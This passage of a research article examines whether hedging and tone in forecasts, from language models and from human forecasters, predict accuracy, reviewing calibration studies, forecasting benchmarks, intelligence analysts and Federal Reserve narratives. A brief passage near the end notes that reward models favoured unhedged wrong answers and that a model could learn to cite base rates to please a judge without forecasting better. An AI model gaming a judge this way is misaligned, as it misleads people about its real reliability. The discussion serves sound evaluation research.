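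Band and colleagues trained a model directly to produce calibrated wording. They first taught it to write summaries that stated how often each claim appeared in repeated samples, then rewarded it when a simulated reader of its text gave a high probability to the right answer. Its texts were much better calibrated than those of a version trained only to be accurate, and about as accurate on trivia.

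In 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* added a way to correct the wording of a finished answer. The method estimates the range of probabilities that readers would take from the whole statement, adjusts the average using questions with known answers, and retrieves hedging expressions that fit the corrected value. A model then rewrites the answer with them. For Writer B, the method would correct 70% to 40% and replace "likely" with a weaker word.

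This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions from the same set as the training examples, and reduced a measure of how much the truth would surprise readers by up to 66%. The paper calls this second property "faithfulness", although it concerns the correct answer and not the model's own confidence. Both measures also improved on average when the correction came from a different set of questions. But the "readers" in the tests were three small language models and the answers were factual, so it is still unclear how well the method would work for forecasts.

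### Results on future events

Uncertainty about a fact comes from ignorance, but forecasts also involve chance, so some events that a calibrated forecaster calls "likely" won't happen. A hedge that predicts errors on trivia may therefore not predict excess error in forecasts.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared model forecasts with the results of 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. For a sample of 100 events, a judge model also rated how well each written explanation recognized the uncertainty of the prediction, from 1 to 5:

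| Model | Recognition of uncertainty | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.94 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.75 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.74 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 3.66 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.87 | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The rating identified Llama 4 Scout as the weakest forecaster but did little to distinguish the others. Claude and Gemini had almost identical ratings, yet Gemini's calibration error was more than 50% larger than Claude's. The evidence is thin, since it covers only five models, all from 2025, but it suggests that an explanation can discuss uncertainty well even when its probabilities are not calibrated.

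*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, published in May 2026, examined individual forecasts on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the tested models' training data ended. Each model gave a probability and then reported its confidence in that forecast. Forecasts with higher self-reported confidence did not reliably have better Brier scores. The variation among repeated forecasts was a better guide to accuracy, though less so for the most uncertain forecasts.

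The researchers also trained a small model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, on both outcomes and human forecasts to turn each forecast into a mixture of five Beta distributions. Using the mixture's average as a corrected probability lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. The mixture's variance, or spread, rose consistently with the Brier score.

Part of that last result is automatic. For a single Beta distribution with mean μ, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1), which is largest near 50% if α + β is fixed. Forecasts near 50% also have the highest expected Brier scores, even when perfectly calibrated. Repeating the test with excess error would show how much the variance is related to actual mistakes.

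In the same study, there was no sign that the written reasoning contained much information that the probability lacked. Giving the calibrator Claude's reasoning as well as its probability changed the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.125. With Llama 3.3 70B's reasoning, the score went from 0.136 to 0.137. The calibrator had only a billion parameters and may have missed useful details in the text, so a stronger model might do better.

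In these two studies, someone else wrote the questions, but Soru and Marshall's system also chose what to predict. In February 2024, it generated 150 forecasts on 15 topics, and an automated fact checker looked for the outcomes in October, about 240 days later. A manual check found no errors in the fact checker's 150 verdicts. On 72 test forecasts, the system's Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o when it estimated the probabilities without the extra steps.

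Soru and Marshall describe 0.186 as 26% better than chance, taking chance to be 0.25. But if three quarters of the events happened, someone who gave each a 75% chance would score 0.1875, almost the same as the system. This could happen when a system picks its own events, since it may pick mostly likely ones. Because the probabilities didn't come from the wording, the study is more useful as a method for checking model-written forecasts than as evidence about their language.

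### Claims that drop out

Forecasting studies usually leave out anything they can't score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary". This exclusion is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but applying it to the example forecast would remove four of the six sentences.

Leaving vague claims out of the score can make a writer look more accurate than they are. If Writer C also wrote 30 sentences such as "AI could transform medicine", C's Brier score would still be 0.0475, although only 40% of the 50 claims would count. A model that states safe predictions precisely and risky ones vaguely will therefore look like an excellent forecaster. Reporting the commitment rate beside the Brier score shows when this is happening.

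Vague claims can also distort the score when they are included in it. One version of Band and colleagues' model wrote more accurate biographies than the version trained for accuracy. They attribute this to a higher proportion of less precise claims that still counted as correct. A claim like "She worked in motor racing" is easier to get right than one that gives a job title and a year.

A researcher can test whether a model is vaguer about harder events by writing a precise question for each excluded claim and asking the model for a probability in a new conversation. Once the outcomes are known, the researcher can compare the scores on these questions with the scores on the claims that were precise from the start. The new scores don't belong in the original total because the original text didn't contain those precise predictions.

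### Outcomes the model already knows

Forecasts about past events can be scored immediately, but the answers may be in the model's training data. If the model has memorized an outcome, it will probably state it firmly and correctly, while hedging about events it hasn't memorized. Hedging would then predict errors on old questions even if it didn't predict them on new ones.

Models' recall of past events is also uneven. When *LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested it, everything GPT-5 recalled about economic and political events was correct. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that they recognized events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. Asking a model whether it remembers the outcome is therefore an unreliable way to remove leaked questions. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which telling models to ignore what they had learned did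 not reproduce real ignorance.

Comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data ends helps, but the cutoff date has to be right for each model. Li and colleagues treat every question that resolved after June 30, 2025 as new to the Claude models. By their own figures, Sonnet 4.6's training data extends to January 2026, and 488 of the 1,152 questions it answered from this set had resolved before then.

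Search can leak outcomes too. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so Soru and Marshall must have calculated their probabilities at least two months after the system wrote the forecasts. Their system searches the news before estimating a probability, so it could have found some of the outcomes unless the search excluded articles published after February. The safest design is to save the text and the probabilities on the same day and score only events that happen later.

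### How many forecasts are needed

Ten forecasts are too few to show that Writer B is poorly calibrated. If "likely" events happen 70% of the time, four or fewer out of ten will happen about 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 20 calibrated writers should therefore expect about one to have a record as poor as B's. Writer C's record isn't conclusive either, because a writer whose "almost certain" events happen only 85% of the time would still get at least 19 out of 20 right about 18% of the time.

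Measuring how often events described as "likely" happen, with a margin of error of five percentage points, takes about 320 independent forecasts that use the word. A margin of ten points takes about 80. Evaluators will often have to group rarer phrases with others of similar meaning.

Seventy-two questions is a small sample for comparing two models, even when both answer the same ones. Li and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024 on 1,502 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.035. If errors varied as much in Soru and Marshall's 72-question test, the margin of error would be about 0.048, nearly as large as the 0.050 gap between their system and GPT-4o. Soru and Marshall also report that their system underestimated events about climate change and overestimated those about energy, but 72 forecasts on 15 topics average only about five per topic.

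Forecasts from a single scenario provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. If all ten of B's "likely" events depended on continued investment in AI, one market crash could have prevented six of them. The researcher should then treat all ten forecasts as one group, like repeated answers to the same question.

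## What the texts of human forecasters show

Human forecasters have written extensively about events whose outcomes are now known. Researchers have used these texts to test whether people who hedge more forecast better, and whether the optimism or pessimism of a text provides information that the forecast itself leaves out. Some of the results could apply to models, but people and models learn to write in very different ways.

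### Tentative wording and skill

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can estimate the chance of an event and explain why. They took yes-or-no questions that closed before April 2019 and kept only forecasts that came with an explanation, from people who had written at least five. That left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people.

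Users of the site choose their own questions, so someone can get a low Brier score by picking easy ones. Zong and colleagues therefore compared each score with those of everyone else who answered the same question, and ranked people by their average adjusted score.

The 500 best forecasters wrote a larger share of uncertain sentences than the 500 worst, according to a detector trained on Wikipedia sentences from the CoNLL-2010 task. The best forecasters also used less emotional wording and wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were typical of the top group, and "there will be" of the bottom group.

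The main comparison gives only the direction and statistical significance of these differences, not their size. A program that predicted from the whole text which group a person belonged to was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Some of the link with hedging may simply reflect the probabilities people gave. Someone who gives an event 15% will naturally write "unlikely", while someone who gives it 0% will write "won't happen" and get a very bad score if it does. The study didn't test whether the hedges add any information beyond the probabilities.

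Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked for the same link in two sets of tournament forecasts in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*. Their preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, gives the correlations. In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid online workers, people who used more tentative words were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). In the Good Judgment Project, an earlier four-year tournament, the correlation was 0.03, which is not significantly different from zero. The second set was about four times larger, so a correlation of 0.17 would very likely have been statistically significant there.

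The Good Judgment Project also randomly assigned some people to training in probability. The training improved their accuracy but reduced their use of tentative words by about four per thousand words, from roughly 55. Tentative wording is therefore not a reliable sign of skill, even among people.

### Why the sign can reverse

Zong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 16,044 notes that stock analysts wrote between 2014 and 2018, each estimating a company's earnings per share. This time they measured each forecast's error against the same analyst's usual error. The 4,000 most accurate notes by this measure contained fewer uncertain statements than the 4,000 least accurate.

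Both findings can be true, because one compares people and the other compares forecasts by the same person. Here is an invented example with two analysts:

| Analyst | Company | Uncertain sentences | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Stable | 20% | 5% |
| Skilled | Volatile | 40% | 15% |
| Unskilled | Stable | 10% | 15% |
| Unskilled | Volatile | 30% | 35% |

Each analyst is more accurate when writing firmly. But the skilled analyst hedges more (in 30% of sentences on average, compared with 20%) and has a smaller average error (10%, compared with 25%).

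Zong and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their evidence for it is weak. Among the 19 analysts in the data, those who hedged more tended to have smaller average errors, with a rank correlation of −0.24. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.2, so there may be no relationship. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that they also didn't adjust these averages for how hard each analyst's companies were to predict.

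The pattern within each analyst's notes may partly reflect how the study measured errors. It divided the gap between the estimate and the actual earnings by the actual earnings. A miss of 10 cents is a 5% error for a company that earns $2 a share and a 50% error for one that earns 20 cents. Analysts probably hedge more about companies with thin profits, so those companies could account for both the hedged notes and the large errors. This might also be why the inaccurate notes contained more negative words. In that case, a hedge would still be a useful warning about the company, but it wouldn't show that the analyst knew which estimates were weak.

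### Base rates and opposing views

The use of comparison classes, groups of similar past cases that show how often something happens, was one of two other features of the text that predicted accuracy in both of Karvetski and colleagues' data sets. On a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch was in 2017, which is a first step towards estimating a base rate.

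The other feature was dialectical complexity, meaning how far a text weighs opposing views against each other. An existing program scored it from 1 to 7. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| Feature of a person's explanations | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 |

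The largest of these correlations, 0.32, accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. In the 2019 tournament, both features had correlations above 0.70 with word count, but they still predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did. The program that detected comparison classes had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings, but its ratings predicted accuracy better than forecasters' own reports of whether they had used a comparison class. In the same year, the correlation with accuracy was 0.33 for the program and 0.15 for the forecasters' reports.

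More accurate forecasters also wrote more about the past in both tournaments, as Zong and colleagues had found, but the link was weaker (0.13 in 2019). The published abstract leaves this link out of the main findings, although the preprint's abstract included it.

These results support counting words like "however" separately from hedges, rather than in one lexicon as Stevanović did. Such words often introduce an opposing view, and weighing opposing views was a more consistent sign of skill than tentative wording. Unlike the writer of sentence 3 in the example forecast, the forecasters also had to give a probability after weighing both sides.

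### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Intelligence reports usually express uncertainty in words alone, which makes them a closer match for model-written prose. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from such reports and could convert the wording of 2,013 into probabilities. These forecasts were well calibrated overall and distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, but they were underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%.

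Their earlier paper, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), describes the method in detail. It covers 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who worked on the Middle East and Africa. Their unit gave each term a fixed value, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". The analysts recorded these numbers, but the finished reports contained only the words, as Mandel explains in the magazine Policy Options.

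The analysts' forecasts had a very good Brier score of 0.074 (0.016 for calibration error, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.240 for base uncertainty). On average, their probabilities were about eight points too close to 50%. The typical gap was about 11 points for harder forecasts and four for easier ones, and it was also larger for forecasts that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to skeptical managers and officials. This fits Hyland's account of hedges that protect the writer, but nobody varied the pressure on the analysts to test it.

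The 2017 paper found little support for the idea that the analysts did well because they chose easy topics. The reports' most prominent judgments were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95%, which should include the easiest cases, showed worse discrimination than the others.

How cautious the wording looks also depends on the reader. In the student survey described earlier, the median value for "almost certain" was 95%, whereas the Canadian unit used 90%. A reader who took the phrase to mean 95% would find the unit's "almost certain" forecasts less underconfident than they appear at 90%.

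Underconfidence can be corrected if it is stable. Replacing 75% with 90%, and 90% with 100%, along with similar changes below 50%, reduced the typical calibration error in the 2014 study from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But these corrections would probably help less with new forecasts, because Mandel and Barnes chose them using the same forecasts they tested them on. They also advise other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the corrections.

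The remaining 1,609 forecasts in the 2017 study, or 44%, were too imprecise to convert. In an invented example of the style from *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, the writer has "moderate confidence" that a country will be "more at risk" of violence and "cannot rule out" a confrontation, but never indicates how likely the violence is. When Mandel and Barnes counted all these forecasts as 50%, the full set still did far better than guessing, so their conclusion about the analysts' overall skill doesn't depend on excluding the vague forecasts. However, a policymaker who has to act on one of those forecasts still can't tell how likely the event is.

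### Tone that improved on the numbers

Before each meeting on interest rates, the staff of the US Federal Reserve used to write the Greenbook, a document with numerical forecasts of the economy and a narrative explaining them. In *The power of narrative sentiment in economic forecasts*, Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2023) scored the tone of these narratives with a list of positive and negative words. When the narrative was more positive, economic growth tended to turn out higher than the staff had forecast, and unemployment lower.

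In the 2021 working paper by Sharpe and colleagues, which covers 1970 to 2009, tone explained 4% of the variation in errors in the staff's forecasts of growth over the next four quarters, and 12% after smoothing out its short-term swings. Tone didn't predict whether inflation would be above or below the forecast.

Finding warm language in a forecast might seem to be evidence of optimism. To see why it wasn't here, let f be the forecast of growth, o the actual growth and T the tone, and fit a line to the errors:

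$$o - f = a + bT$$

Suppose the staff forecast 2.5% growth twice, once with a cheerful narrative and once with a gloomy one. There are three possible patterns:

| Growth after cheerful text | Growth after gloomy text | Sign of b | Meaning of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 1.5% | positive | information missing from the number |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | zero | style, or information already in the number |
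| 2.0% | 3.0% | negative | a sign that the number is biased in the same direction |

Sharpe and colleagues found the first pattern. The numerical forecasts were too pessimistic when the text was cheerful and too optimistic when it was gloomy, so a reader could have improved them by adjusting them in the direction of the text's tone.

This result is about changes in tone. Most Greenbooks contained far more positive words than negative ones, but the sign of b can't show whether the staff's normal tone was too cheerful. If their forecasts were too high on average, that would affect a instead.

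Most of the extra information in the text was about bad outcomes. Gloomy text was a sign that growth might fall far below the forecast, but cheerful text gave little indication that it might rise far above it. A single number can't express that kind of risk. When the staff forecast growth below 2.5%, the forecast alone explained almost none of the variation in actual growth, while the forecast and the smoothed tone together explained 31%.

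The result hardly changed when Sharpe and colleagues accounted for recent revisions to the staff's numbers, so it probably didn't arise because the staff updated those numbers more slowly than the text. The Greenbook's tone also predicted errors in private forecasts, so the information it contained was not specific to the staff's own numbers.

The evidence comes from one institution and only seven US recessions. The measure of tone also depends on which words are counted. Scores from Loughran and McDonald's list had a correlation of only 0.16 with those of Sharpe and colleagues, so another researcher could have measured something quite different and also called it tone.

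Federal Reserve staff, who were writing for policymakers in a document that stayed secret for years, had little reason to sound cheerful, but company managers talking to investors do. Chen, Montone and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Forecasts*, found that the tone of managers on earnings calls predicts how analysts revise their forecasts, and that these revisions lead to systematic errors. The tone of the managers' prepared presentations was more strongly linked to the revisions than the tone of their answers to questions. Tone can therefore inform or mislead readers, depending partly on why the writer chose it.

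### What carries over to models

A person's wording and accuracy often have a common cause. Someone who looks up past cases and considers how they might be wrong will probably forecast better and write differently. In models, developers can change the wording without improving the forecasts. The reward models described earlier gave higher scores to answers without hedges even when the answers were wrong, so two models that forecast equally well could hedge at very different rates. A model that sounds like a top human forecaster may therefore not be a good one.

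The Good Judgment Project shows that people, too, can use comparison classes more often without forecasting much better. In its fourth year, it judged some forecasters by how well their explanations followed a set of guidelines, which included using comparison classes. Their explanations grew by about 21 words, and their use of comparison classes rose by about as much as the increase associated with superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier years. But their accuracy rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for superforecasters. A model trained by a judge that rewards references to base rates could learn to do the same.

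Comparisons within a single model are more promising because, if the version, prompt and length stay the same, differences in training can't explain why the model hedges more on one question than on another. The topic still could, and the trivia results described earlier suggest that the link between hedging and errors may be weak.

The analysts' underconfidence doesn't tell us which way models err, so the Canadian corrections could make an overconfident model worse.

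A model's tone is informative only if its text contains something its probability leaves out. In the earlier test with Claude's written reasoning, adding the text hardly improved on the probability alone, but that test did not examine tone separately. Even if a model's text always ends optimistically, a less optimistic ending than usual may still be informative, as it was in the Greenbook.

### An equivalent test for models

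A test for models could use about 500 new yes-or-no questions, following the earlier advice on collecting forecasts and labeling events good or bad. Every model would write an explanation and give a probability for every question, using the same news articles. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* examines whether the best agent's advantage comes from research or from judgment, and sharing the articles would keep differences in research from affecting this test.

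Human forecasters should answer the same questions as the models, from the same articles. If hedging predicts accuracy for the people but not for the models, neither the questions nor the word list can easily explain the difference.

The analysis has to separate differences between models from differences within each one. For model m on question q, let S be the squared error of its probability minus the average squared error of all the models on that question. Let D be its hedge density minus the average hedge density on that question, and let D̄ be the model's average D over all the questions. Then fit:

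$$S_{mq} = a + \beta_B\,\bar{D}_m + \beta_W\,(D_{mq}-\bar{D}_m)$$

A negative β_B would mean that models that hedge more forecast better, as on Good Judgment Open, and a positive β_W would mean that a model forecasts worse where it hedges more than usual, as in the analysts' notes. Hard questions can't produce either result by making all the models hedge more, because every model answers every question. Repeating the analysis with the excess error defined earlier would show whether hedging indicates miscalibration.

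The estimate of β_B will be weak because, like the result for the 19 analysts, it rests on a small sample. With 16 models, even a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.8, and related models from the same company provide less evidence than independent ones. The estimate within each model can be much more precise. Five hundred independent questions would give a correlation a margin of error of about 0.09, which is small enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 but not one of 0.05.

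For tone, the researcher would use only the questions with a good or bad outcome and calculate how much better things turned out than the model forecast. This is the outcome minus the probability for a good event, and the probability minus the outcome for a bad one. If results tend to be better than forecast when a model's text is warmer than usual, its tone contains information, as the Greenbook's did. If they tend to be worse, the warm tone is a sign that the probability is too optimistic.

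Models also allow an experiment that is much harder to do with people. The researcher can ask the same model the same questions again, changing only the requested style. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Requested style | Hedges per thousand words | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.18 |
| Cautious | 30 | 0.18 |
| Firm | 5 | 0.18 |

Here the model's hedging varies sixfold while its accuracy stays the same. A gap in hedging between two models that was no larger than this would be weak evidence of which one forecasts better. If the Brier score also changed, the researcher would need to compare the probabilities under each style, because asking for caution may have moved the forecasts towards 50% as well as changing the wording.
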